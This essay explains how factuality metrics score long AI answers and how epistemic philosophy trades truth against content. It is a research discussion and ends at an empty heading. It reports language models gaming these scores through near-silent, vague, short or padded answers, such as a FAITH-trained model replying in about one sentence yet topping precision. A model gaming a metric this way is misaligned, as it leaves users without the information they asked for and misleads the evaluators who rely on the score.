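# Scoring long AI answers for informative truth: how factuality metrics treat vague, short and padded answers

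## Why an answer can be true and still say too little

Factuality metrics score how much of a language model's writing is true. A language model is a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text, and what it writes is often fluent but wrong. Researchers use factuality metrics to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. A recurring difficulty is that a model can avoid false statements by saying very little, or by saying only what could hardly be false.

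*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early test of truthfulness, put 817 questions to language models on 38 subjects, including health, law and finance. The questions were written so that some people would answer them falsely because of a common misconception. For example, a model asked what happens if you smash a mirror might answer that you will have seven years of bad luck. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so refusals, expressions of doubt and irrelevant true statements all qualified. As Lin and colleagues point out, a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. They therefore also scored informativeness, meaning whether an answer reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

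Human graders labeled each answer from a fixed list, and each label carried a score between 0 and 1. "I have no comment" scored 1.0 for truth. For informativeness, it scored 0.1 if the question had an answer and 1.0 if it had none, as with "Who won the 2032 presidential election?" When asked what voodoo dolls can be used for, the answer "Voodoo dolls have many uses" scored 0.2 for informativeness. "You smash a mirror", in reply to the question about smashing a mirror, received 1.0 for truth and 0 for informativeness.

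The two scores differed widely. The smallest model tested, a version of UnifiedQA with 60 million parameters, gave true answers to 58.0% of the questions, and the best, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gave true answers to 58.1%. But only 8.0% of UnifiedQA's answers and 21.4% of GPT-3's were both true and informative, compared with 87% for a human participant. GPT-3 scored 58.1% with a prompt that told it to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With the ordinary prompt, 20.4% of its answers were true and 18.2% were both true and informative. The cautious prompt therefore raised the share of true answers by nearly 38 percentage points, but the share that were both true and informative by only about 3. It also cut the share of answers that were informative but false from about 79% to 42%, which helps readers because no answer is better than a false one. But a truth score alone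 doesn't show whether a model gives more correct information or just declines to answer more often.

TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. Its best-known result was that larger models were less truthful, but *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's makers, reports that the top scorers are now often the most capable models. The popular multiple-choice versions are also dated. *BenchMarker* (2026) found 47% of the items online, and Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, could separate right from wrong answers with considerable accuracy using six surface features. The multiple-choice format also doesn't measure informativeness, because a model that must pick from a list cannot decline to answer or give a vague answer.

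The old effect persists when models write their own answers. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had people grade answers to 100 of the questions in five languages. The base version of Llama-3-70B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, was truthful 36% of the time in English and 58% in Spanish. But only 67% of its Spanish answers were informative, against 98% in English, and they attribute the apparent advantage in Spanish to replies like "no comment". The instruction-trained models in the same comparison seldom gave uninformative answers. Flat refusal may therefore be a shrinking problem on short questions like these, but a model has more ways to be uninformative in a long answer.

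### Scoring a long answer

A biography or an explanation is rarely true or false as a whole, so researchers usually split it into claims. A claim is a short statement from a longer answer that a reader can check on its own. Papers also call it an "atomic fact" or "atom". For example, "She was born in Lyon in 1921" contains two claims, one about the place and one about the year.

Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, an open version of the widely used metric FActScore, give a plain account of the procedure. A language model first splits each sentence of the answer into claims. For each claim, a search step then fetches passages from a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and a model reads the claim next to the passages and gives a verdict, true or false. The last step combines the verdicts. If the answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, the score is

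factual precision = S / T.

Every claim has the same weight in this fraction, whether it names the discovery that made someone famous or the street where they lived. The fraction also counts only the claims an answer makes, so it does not measure what the answer leaves out, as Lage and Ostermann note.

A scorer can also mark a true claim "unsupported", just as it would a false one, if its search step fails to find the right passage. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore, an automatic scorer, had already judged. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Wrong rejections lower the tested model's score, and they probably affect obscure details most, because a search is most likely to miss those.

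Precision does not measure what an answer leaves out. Coverage, usually called recall in formulas, is how much of what a good answer should contain is present and true. Measuring it requires a list of what the answer should have said. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, built such lists from retrieved documents and tested six models on three sets of prompts. On biographies and on LongForm, a set of varied instructions, every model had higher precision than coverage. The gap was wide on LongForm, where GPT-4o-mini scored 33.4% for precision and 7.2% for coverage. On LongFact, a set of fact-seeking prompts, three of the six models had higher coverage than precision. So incompleteness is common but not universal, and its size depends on how long the list of required facts is.

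Specificity is how precisely a claim describes its subject. A date given to the day, for example, is more specific than a year. In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues accept answers at three levels of specificity to the question of where Walt Disney's body is. They accept that it was interred in Forest Lawn Memorial Park, in Glendale, California, or in the U.S. All three answers are true, and anyone who knows the first knows the other two, but not the reverse. Abstention means giving no answer or saying "I don't know". A filler claim is a true claim that does not help to answer the question. The term comes from Amatya and colleagues, who found filler claims in roughly two fifths of the long answers they examined.

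### Four biographies of one person

Suppose someone asks four models for a biography of the same chemist, and the checking step makes no mistakes.

The first model writes a detailed answer with 20 claims about the day and town of her birth, her teachers, her posts, and her main results with their dates. Sixteen are true and four are false. The second writes a short answer with three claims, all true: she was a chemist, she was French, and she worked on polymers. The third writes a vague answer with 20 claims, all true, which cover the same points as the detailed answer but are less specific. For example, she was born in Europe in the first half of the twentieth century, studied at a university, and published several papers. The fourth writes a padded answer with 40 claims. Of these, 36 are true, but 24 of the true ones are filler, such as that Lyon is a city in France or that polymers are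 large molecules.

| Answer | Claims | True | False | Filler | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Vague | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 40 | 36 | 4 | 24 | 0.90 |

For a reader who wants to learn about the chemist's life, the detailed answer is the most useful of the four, but it ranks last. The padded answer ranks higher even though it contains just as many errors and fewer useful truths. Its filler only dilutes the errors. Without it, 12 of the remaining 16 claims are true, a precision of 0.75.

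Precision ranks the detailed answer last however serious its errors are, because it does not measure their seriousness. That ranking is sometimes right, since the reader does not know which four of the 20 claims are false. If the subject were a drug dose rather than a chemist, three safe claims might well be worth more than those 20. Precision also fails to distinguish the short answer from the vague one, although a reader would learn different things from them.

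The problem is general. Suppose an answer has T claims, S of them true, and we add another that has probability p of being true. Expected precision changes from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1). It rises if p is greater than S/T, the share of existing claims that are true, and falls if p is smaller, regardless of what the new claim says. If the detailed answer gains a date that the model is 75% sure of, its expected precision falls slightly, from 0.80 to about 0.798. If it gains the claim that the chemist had parents, its expected precision rises to about 0.81. Making a claim less specific never lowers expected precision, because whatever makes the specific claim true also makes the less specific one true.

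### Silence, brevity, vagueness and padding

These are the four ways to avoid error, and models have taken each of them in practice.

An answer with no claims has a precision of 0/0, so whoever designs the metric has to decide how to score it. That decision can greatly change a model's score. Amatya and colleagues tested a model trained with FAITH, a method meant to make models more factual, on a set of fact-seeking instructions. Its replies contained 0.1 claims on average. Its precision was 0.101 when replies without claims counted as zero, and 0.781 when they were left out.

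The same model is the clearest example of brevity. When asked for biographies, it wrote about one sentence and made 0.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 12 for the model it started from. Yet it had the highest precision of the six models compared, 0.374 against 0.351 for the starting model. The difference was not statistically significant, but a model that wrote so little should not have ranked near the top. Its coverage score was 0.019, compared with 0.472 for the starting model.

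Some benchmarks favor short answers even more, because they fail an answer for a single unsupported claim. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of passing, an answer with three claims passes 94% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 67%. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, use such a rule for answers that must be based on a given document, and they recognized that it could be exploited with evasive answers. Their examples are mostly of vagueness. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document fully supports that reply, but the person asking learns nothing from it.

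Their remedy is a second check, in which judge models decide whether the answer addresses the request at all. If it does not, it counts as inaccurate. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The change of rank means little, since the top two models were within the margin of error of each other both before and after. The drop in scores is better evidence that such answers occur, and it may understate how often, because an answer failed only if all three judges rejected it. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the check in the later version described in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Because the verdict is yes or no, the check can reject an empty reply, but among answers that pass, it gives no more credit for an exact date than for a century.

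Padding is harder to notice because a padded answer looks thorough. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that a judge model considered irrelevant, the precision of the models that wrote long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. These figures are upper limits because the judge also removed some useful claims. In a manual check, it was right about nearly all the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

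Rewarding models for saying more also encourages them to guess, which is easiest to see with short factual questions. Cheng and colleagues report two scores for such questions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. It treats a wrong answer the same as no answer, so a model scores best by always guessing. Attempted accuracy is the share a model gets right among the questions it tries to answer, so a model can raise it by declining questions that look difficult. OpenAI's o3 declined 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%. GPT-5 had the higher attempted accuracy (64.3% to 58.2%), but o3 had the higher accuracy (57.0% to 55.7%). Which model is more factual depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one, and neither score specifies this.

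Long answers raise the same problem and give a model more ways to avoid errors. A metric can add coverage to precision, as F1@K does, or weight each claim by how informative it is, much as some philosophers propose valuing a belief for both its truth and its content. Either change rewards a model for saying more, but also encourages guessing. Any such score should be judged by whether it discourages silence, brevity, vagueness and padding without rewarding guesses.

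## Truth and content as two aims of belief

Philosophers have long recognized the conflict between saying more and avoiding error. In *The Will to Believe* (1897), William James gave anyone who wants knowledge two commandments, to know the truth and to avoid error, and insisted that they are "two separable laws". Believing a truth may keep a person from believing a falsehood, but they can also avoid that falsehood without believing the truth, either by believing a different falsehood or by having no belief on the subject. Someone who cared only about avoiding error should therefore believe nothing.

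James thought that W. K. Clifford, a mathematician who condemned belief on insufficient evidence, had come close to recommending that we believe nothing in order to avoid error. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. But James also wrote that where little depends on a question, we can give up the chance of truth and wait for evidence. He thought this was almost always the case in science. He made an exception for discovery, where he thought the most useful investigator is eager for one answer and equally nervous about being wrong.

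James left the balance between the two laws to temperament. Others have since put numbers on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains. Epistemic utility measures how good it is to hold or accept a belief, judged only by aims such as truth and content. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false belief −W, and no belief 0. Believing a claim with probability p is then worth pR − (1 − p)W on average, which is positive when p is greater than W/(R + W). With R = 1 and W = 2, a person should believe only claims that are more than 67% likely, while with R = 2 and W = 3, the threshold is 60%. Two people with these different values can therefore reasonably differ over whether to believe a claim they both think is 65% likely.

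These numbers represent caution, but not how much information a belief contains. If every true belief earns the same R, the best claims are the most probable ones. The claim that a chemist was born in Europe then scores higher, on average, than the claim that she was born in Lyon, and the claim that she was born somewhere scores higher still.

### Content as possibilities ruled out

The usual measure of content is how many possibilities a claim rules out. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, by Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1952), works out this measure for very simple languages. Its running example is a census of three people, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be one of four types, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 complete descriptions of the three. "a is female" is true in 32 of them and rules out the other 32.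 "a is a young male and b is a young female" is true in only four and rules out 60.

To get a number, they give each description a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. If m is the total weight of the descriptions in which a sentence is true, then

content = 1 − m.

With equal weights, "a is female" has a content of 0.5, the longer sentence about 0.94, and "a is male or female" 0. A contradiction rules out every description, so it has the maximum content, 1, and is, in their phrase, "too informative to be true".

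Content in this sense doesn't depend on truth, so a false sentence can have a lot of it. It also doesn't depend on what a reader finds new. "17 × 19 = 323" has no content because it could not have been false, although Carnap and Bar-Hillel grant that some people might learn something from it. They also define relative content, which is what a sentence adds to one already known. To someone who knows that a is a young male, "a is male" adds nothing. Even unrelated sentences can have less content together than the sum of their separate contents. For example, "a is female" and "b is female" each have a content of 0.5, but together they have 0.75.

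Whatever the evidence, a claim can never be more probable than a weaker claim it implies. The probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which it is true. "She was born in France" is true in every possibility in which "she was born in Lyon" is true, so it is at least as probable. The stronger claim has more content, however, because the claim about Lyon rules out everything that the claim about France does, and other French towns as well.

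The argument applies only to pairs of claims in which one implies the other. The claim that Paris is the capital of France rules out many possibilities, yet it is far more certain than the claim that a tossed coin will land heads. So an informative answer need not be risky if the evidence is good.

### Popper and closeness to the truth

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought high probability was the wrong aim for science because it would favor theories that say little. He wanted bold theories with a lot of content. But bold theories usually turn out to be false, and a preference for content alone can't explain why one false theory is better than another. Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, quotes Popper's example that we may have reason to think Einstein's theory of gravity is false and still want to call it a better approximation to the truth than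 Newton's. Popper called this closeness to the truth verisimilitude.

Karl Popper first defined one theory as closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without adding any false ones, or fewer false consequences without losing any true ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) recounts, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974 that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another by this definition.

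To prove this, suppose a theory has a false consequence f, and we add a true claim t that did not follow from it. The new theory implies "t and f", which is false. The old theory did not imply this, because it did not imply t. So adding the truth also added a falsehood. Now suppose we remove a false consequence g but keep f. The old theory implied "either f is false or g is true", because it implied g. That sentence is true, since f is false. But the new theory can't imply it, because together with f it would imply g. So removing the falsehood also removed a truth.

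Counting only a theory's true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, rewards adding anything at all to a false theory. The claim that there are nine planets, all made of green cheese, would be closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine, because it has all the same true consequences and some more.

Later philosophers have tried many repairs, some of which measure how far apart possibilities are. They need some such measure because truth value and content alone can't distinguish a small error from a large one. The claims that there are ten planets and that there are ten billion planets are both false and have roughly the same content. Anyone scoring a biography faces the same problem when one date is wrong by a year and another is wrong by a century.

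### Levi's rule

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the American philosopher Isaac Levi treated accepting an answer as a kind of bet. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, traces most of Levi's later work to this book. A person choosing an answer starts with a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. An answer keeps one or more of them and rejects any others. The most specific answers keep a single possibility, and the vaguest keeps the whole list, which is equivalent to giving no answer.

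Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, derives the value of an answer from two aims, avoiding error and gaining information. Let P(H) be the probability that answer H is true, and M(H) the share of the possibilities that H leaves open, so that its content is 1 − M(H). The utility of accepting H is a weighted average, with weight α on truth (1 if H is true, 0 if false) and weight 1 − α on content. Its expected value is

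αP(H) + (1 − α)(1 − M(H)).

Dividing by α and dropping a constant leaves the order of the answers unchanged and gives a simpler formula:

expected utility = P(H) − qM(H), where q = (1 − α)/α.

Levi requires that no false answer be worth more than a true one. Truth must then have at least half the weight, which keeps q between 0 and 1. In *Potential Answers*, Olsson (2006) describes q as the person's degree of boldness.

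P and M are both sums over the possibilities that the answer keeps, so keeping a possibility with probability p and share m adds p − qm to the total. The best answer therefore keeps every possibility whose probability is greater than q times its share and rejects every one whose probability is less. When the two are equal, the total is the same either way, and Levi keeps the possibility, which gives the more cautious answer.

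Suppose the five horses in a race have a 60%, 18%, 14%, 6% and 2% chance of winning. With equal shares of 0.2, a horse stays in the answer if its chance is at least 0.2q. The table gives the expected utility of naming the favorite alone, the first two horses, and so on.

| Answer | P | M | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favorite | 0.60 | 0.2 | **0.40** | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
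| One of the first two | 0.78 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| One of the first three | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.32 | **0.62** | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| One of the first four | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.58 | **0.82** | 0.98 |
| One of the five | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | **1.00** |

With q = 1, a horse needs a 20% chance of winning to stay in the answer, and only the favorite has that. With q = 0.5 it needs 10%, which leaves the first three horses, and with q = 0.2 it needs 4%, which leaves all but the last. With q = 0, content has no value, so the best answer is that one of the five horses will win. James's person who cares only about avoiding error would give this answer. Someone who cared only about content would do even worse, because their best answer would be a contradiction, since nothing has more content.

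In the column for q = 0.5, naming the favorite scores 0.50, the same as saying "I don't know", while naming three horses scores 0.62. A person of this boldness would gain nothing by naming the favorite but would gain by giving the vaguer answer, so a vague answer can be the best use of the evidence.

M must differ from P, the person's own probabilities. If the two were the same, the expected utility would be (1 − q)P(H), and for any q below 1 the safest answer would again score highest. Levi explicitly separates them, against Popper, Carnap and Bar-Hillel. In Levi's account, P measures the risk of error and M reflects what the person wants from an answer. The shares M assigns to answers need not be equal. For example, an inquirer who values simple explanations can give them smaller shares, so that accepting one counts as a larger gain.

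Levi objects to accepting every claim whose probability passes some threshold, because the accepted claims can together imply a claim that falls below it. In the horse race, each of the four outsiders is at least 82% likely to lose, so with a threshold of 81% we would accept that each will lose. Together these four claims imply that the favorite will win, but we would not accept that, because it is only 60% likely. Levi avoids this problem by choosing the whole answer at once. He also doesn't think that reporting the probabilities would serve the same purpose, because in his view a judgment that a claim is highly probable is neither true nor false.

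### What a false answer costs

Levi's formula is easier to compare with a factuality score if we measure everything from silence, which is worth 1 − q. A true answer then earns q times its content, and a false answer earns q times its content minus 1. So an answer is worth giving when

q × content > the probability that it is false.

With q = 1, naming the favorite scores 0.8 if the horse wins and −0.2 if it loses. With q = 0.2, those scores fall to 0.16 and −0.84.

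The error penalty therefore shrinks as a false answer becomes more specific, because content earns credit even when it is false. This is odd from a reader's point of view, since someone who reads that a chemist was born in Tokyo on March 5, when she was born in Lyon, is more misled than someone who reads only that she was born in Asia. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (3)* raises a related objection. If experiments have refuted every available theory, they all have a probability of 0, so only content counts. Newton's mechanics combined with the stories of the Greek gods would then be better than Newton's mechanics alone.

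I think Levi has a good reply when the task is to choose an answer. Someone who knows that a theory is false can always stay silent, and as long as q is no more than 1, silence is never worse than accepting a known falsehood. But someone who scores finished answers has to rank false ones against each other, so the objection still applies to scoring. The scorer would have to remove the credit for false content or add a measure of distance from the truth.

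The formula also doesn't settle what q should be. In *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, Nick Treanor, a philosopher who rejects James's division into two aims, discusses an example from Wayne Riggs. Two inspectors at a widget company have orders to ship many working widgets and no defective ones. Mr. Nervous ships a single widget all year, and it works. Ms. Careless ships 90,000 that work and 10,000 that don't. Factual precision would rank Mr. Nervous first, with 1.00 against 0.90. Riggs thinks that which inspector did better depends on how the company weighs its two goals, and that for beliefs the weights must come from somewhere else, such as our practical interests or a deeper intellectual goal like understanding.

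### Trivial truths

Content differs from importance. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, imagines two doors. Behind one is the exact distance between two grains of sand, and behind the other is the truth that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Any inquirer would choose the second. Many philosophers have concluded that inquiry must aim at something more than truth. William Alston reports the common complaint that if we only wanted more truths, we could do no better than memorize telephone directories.

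Treanor replies that the comparison is unfair, because one sentence need not hold one unit of truth. "Affan has a daughter and a son" contains more truth than "Affan has a daughter", so preferring it is just preferring more truth. The difference is often not visible in the grammar. Bertrand Russell pointed out that "Socrates is dead" combines two claims, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Counting sentences is therefore a poor way to measure truth, because sentences vary widely in how much truth they contain. The truth about stars may just contain more truth than the one about sand.

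This shows that the argument about the two doors is incomplete, but Treanor's reply has its own weakness if we measure the amount of truth by the possibilities ruled out. A seven-digit telephone number rules out all but one of ten million combinations, so by that measure a telephone directory contains a great deal of truth. Treanor would need a different measure to explain why nobody should memorize one. Hu (2016) also finds the reply unsuccessful, although he too defends veritism, the view that true belief is the only thing with basic value in inquiry.

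Other veritists accept that some truths are worth more than others. Duncan Pritchard rejects the idea that a veritist must value all true beliefs equally, and Reuben Sass argues that significance matters but gets its value entirely from the value of truth. According to *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* (2023), critics answer that anyone who ranks truths by significance has given up the claim that true belief itself is the basic value.

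Both sides of this debate can give some truths more weight, so for scoring answers, how the weights enter the score matters more than which side is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on epistemic utility gives an example in which a belief about fundamental physics earns 10 if true and −20 if false, while a belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park earns 1 or −2. The physics belief matters ten times as much, but the threshold for accepting either belief is 67% confidence. Scaling the reward and penalty together gives a writer with limited space a reason to put physics before grass, but no reason to take greater risks over physics. Raising only the reward would give the writer a reason to take those risks.

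### Whether truths can be counted

The argument about sentences is a problem for more than the example of the two doors. If truths have no standard size, counting the truths a person believes may not measure anything. In *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, Treanor imagines someone who believes, of each point on a one-inch line, that it is a point, and who therefore has infinitely many true beliefs. A second person believes the same about another line and also knows everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The second person plainly knows more, but does not have a greater number of true beliefs.

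Breaking sentences down into their simplest parts doesn't avoid the difficulty either. "Mark is a bachelor" seems to contain three truths: that he is male, adult and unmarried. "It is raining" looks like one truth, but "there is precipitation" is less informative, so it would have to count as less than one. The same problem arises in the horse race, where "the favorite will win" is one claim but could also be written as four, each saying that a different horse will lose.

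Treanor instead proposes measuring how similar a person's picture of the world is to the world. He imagines robots that must describe a cubic mile around Chimborazo, a mountain in Ecuador. One robot's description fits a deflating football. Another describes a mountain of the right size, but made of the wrong rock, under water and topped with mayonnaise. A third gets everything right except that its mountain is a millimeter too low. The descriptions clearly get better from the first to the third, even though each contains infinitely many truths and infinitely many falsehoods.

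On this account truth is a single aim, and James's two laws both serve it, since true beliefs generally increase the similarity and false ones reduce it. The account also handles near misses, which Levi's rule ignores. But Treanor admits that we have no good theory of similarity, and without one we can't calculate a score. A person who is 60% sure of the favorite must also still decide whether naming it would, on average, do their picture of the world more good than harm.

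Habgood-Coote (2022), in *Knowing More (About Questions)*, accepts most of these complaints about counting but still thinks that counting can work. He proposes counting complete answers to a question, with context playing a part, instead of beliefs or propositions. That at least explains why people can usually count without trouble in practice, since they agree on the question beforehand.

### Which possibilities, and whose question

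The content of a statement depends on how we list the possibilities. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define content only relative to a particular language. Their own language can describe a person as young or old, but it can't express measured quantities such as length and mass. Somebody has to choose the list of possibilities for most facts in a biography.

How we divide the possible outcomes can change the best answer, even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose we divide the race into only two outcomes, that the favorite wins or that another horse does. Each has a share of 0.5, so with q = 0.5, an outcome stays in the answer if its probability is at least 0.25. Both outcomes pass, at 60% and 40%, so the best answer rules out neither. With five outcomes and the same q, the best answer ruled out two horses.

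The effect can be large. Someone might be certain that a chemist was born in 1921 and 90% sure of the exact day, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the rest of the year. If the question is when in the twentieth century she was born, there are about 36,500 possible days, and the year rules out 99% of them. Even with q = 1, the year scores 0.99 and the exact day only about 0.90. If the question is on which day of 1921 she was born, the year rules out nothing and scores 0, while the day still scores about 0.90. So this person should answer the first question with the year and the second with the exact day.

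Levi would not regard this as a defect, because his possibilities are the answers that an inquirer cares to distinguish, and a different question has a different best answer. His approach also handles padding well. If the question is which horse will win a race, the true remark that horses have four legs rules out none of the listed possibilities, so it leaves M unchanged and adds nothing to the score. An uncertain remark of this kind can only lower the score.

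The disadvantage is that somebody must supply the question. "Who will win the race?" implies a list of possible answers, but "write a biography of this chemist" does not. One reader may want her discoveries and another her dates or her politics, so what is filler for one may be what another was looking for.

Even with a clear question, people can disagree about which replies answer it. In *Potential Answers*, Olsson considers someone who wants to predict whether a liquid will turn red, white or blue. Levi treats "red or white" as a possible answer. Olsson objects that it doesn't answer the question, because the person would still want to know the color. It does answer the more modest question of what is the most we can conclude from the present evidence. Levi counters that anyone who insists on a definite conclusion should have to show that partly suspending judgment is worse, rather than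 simply exclude it.

Both points seem right to me. "Red or white" deserves some credit because it rules out blue, and Olsson agrees that it brings the person closer to an answer. But Levi's formula gives no extra credit for settling the question. Someone who has to order matching paint may have no use for the reply until it names one color, so for that person an answer's value doesn't rise smoothly with the share of possibilities it excludes.

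## How specific a good guess should be

Levi's rule gives the best answer for someone with a given degree of boldness, but people rarely calculate anything before they answer. Still, they have firm views about which guesses sound sensible, and philosophers and psychologists have used those views to work out how people trade truth against content.

In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) imagine a student, Latif, choosing between four law schools. Past applicants' choices suggest a 38% chance that he will pick Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. If a friend asks where he will go, "Yale" is a fine guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a very odd guess, although it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%). "Not Yale" is also odd, although it is much more probable than "Yale". So a more probable guess can be a worse one. Setting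 a minimum probability for good guesses doesn't solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to allow "Yale" would also allow "Harvard or Stanford" (50%), which is a bad guess.

Dorst and Mandelkern adopt two principles from the philosopher Ben Holguín that fit this pattern. People may name as many options as they like, but a guess that includes one option must include every option that is more probable. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" breaks this rule because it leaves out Harvard. Holguín also holds that what someone believes about a question is whatever follows from their best guess. If so, a person can believe that Latif will go to Yale while thinking it more likely that he won't.

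### Multiplying truth by content

Dorst and Mandelkern derive the pattern from a formula. A false guess is worth 0, and a true guess is worth J^s, where s is the share of the options that it rules out. J is at least 1 and measures how much the guesser values being informative. If P is the probability that the guess is true, then

expected value = P × J^s.

"Yale or Harvard" and "Yale or Stanford" each rule out half the schools, so the more probable one scores higher whatever J is. A guess therefore never gains by skipping a more probable school in favor of a less probable one. Adding irrelevant detail lowers the score, because "Yale, and it's cold in London today" rules out no more schools than "Yale" and is less likely to be true.

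The table applies the formula to the five-horse race used earlier to illustrate Levi's rule.

| Answer | P | s | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 3 | J = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favorite | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.44 | **2.17** |
| One of the top two | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 1.18 | **1.51** | 2.05 |
| One of the top three | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.92 | **1.21** | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| One of the top four | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
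| One of the five | 1.00 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With J = 1, content has no value and the empty answer is best. As J rises, the best answer drops one horse at a time. "One of the top two" is 1.3 times as probable as the favorite alone, but naming the favorite rules out one more of the five horses. The favorite alone is better when J^(1/5) exceeds 1.3, that is, when J is above about 3.7.

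Levi adds the values of truth and content, but Dorst and Mandelkern multiply them, so under their rule a false answer scores 0. Saying that one of the five horses will win is no better than silence and scores exactly 1, so a false guess always scores 1 less than silence, however specific it is. With J = 5, naming the favorite scores 2.62 more than silence if the horse wins and 1 less if it doesn't. Under Levi's rule, by contrast, the penalty for a false answer shrinks as the answer becomes more specific.

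J also has no upper limit, while Levi's boldness q cannot exceed 1. With four equally weighted schools, Levi's rule keeps any school whose chance is above 25%, even when q is 1. Harvard's chance is 30%, so "Yale" alone is never the best answer under that rule, though it is a natural guess. Under the newer formula, it becomes the best answer once J exceeds 10.25.

Dorst and Mandelkern object to how Levi's rule ranks answers that nobody should choose. If someone with q above 0.76 is asked whether Latif will go to Yale, the rule gives "yes" a negative score, below the contradiction "he will and he won't", which scores 0. They care about such rankings because of an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong concern for social justice, and 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active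 in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every bank teller active in the movement is also a bank teller.

Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people were rating the two statements as guesses. If Linda has an 80% chance of being a feminist given that she is a bank teller, the longer statement is only slightly less probable, and it scores higher once J exceeds 2.44. This can't be the whole explanation, since people sometimes also bet on the less probable statement, even though a bet pays only if the statement is true. But it does suggest a problem with asking people how believable a text is, because added detail can raise the rating while lowering the chance that the text is true.

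### What people guess

The Latif example rests on philosophers' intuitions. *Guesses as compressed probability distributions* (Quillien, Bramley and Lucas) tested the formula on people recruited online. Participants saw boxes of 12 balls in four colors and completed the sentence "The ball drawn from the box will probably be" with any number of the colors. The 64 people who passed the attention checks each made guesses for about 13 boxes. In 98% of guesses, they obeyed Holguín's rule against skipping a more common option, compared with 41% for someone guessing at random. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) reports that almost everyone named all four colors when each had three balls, and most people named one color when it had nine.

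Quillien and colleagues explain such guesses differently. They think a guess gives the listener a rough picture of how likely every outcome is. Someone who hears "red or green" will suppose that red and green are equally likely, and that each is more likely than the colors the speaker left out. The best guess brings the listener's picture closest to the speaker's. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P log(P/Q) over all outcomes, where P is the speaker's probability and Q the listener's. It is zero when P and Q are equal for every outcome.

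A box holds five red balls, three green, three yellow and one blue. If listeners treat each named color as twice as likely as each unnamed one, the gap is 0.056 for "red", 0.065 for "red or green" and 0.046 for "red, green or yellow". Naming two colors is worst because it wrongly suggests that green is more common than yellow. The trade-off formula can't rank two colors below both one and three. Adding green to "red" makes the guess 1.6 times as probable, but then adding yellow makes it only 1.375 times as probable, so under the formula, anyone who thinks green isn't worth adding must think the same of yellow. In the experiment, most people named either one color or three.

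That evidence isn't decisive. A mixture of bold people who name one color and cautious people who name three would produce the same dip in the middle, even if each of them followed the trade-off formula with their own J. The compression theory fitted the whole group better, but individually, 36 of the 64 people fitted the trade-off formula best and 19 fitted the compression theory best. Some people also named a single color every time, which took the fewest clicks. Two studies in which 77 other people rated ready-made guesses give stronger evidence, because some individuals rated both short and long guesses above the ones in between.

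In the rating studies, about half the participants judged guesses mainly by their probability and gave the highest ratings to the guess that named all four colors, which could not be wrong. Yet when people composed their own guesses, that guess was never the most popular unless all the colors were equally common. So people may give high ratings to uninformative answers that they would avoid giving themselves. Quillien and colleagues suspect that probability was the only standard of quality that the raters had an explicit concept of.

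### Near misses and overconfidence

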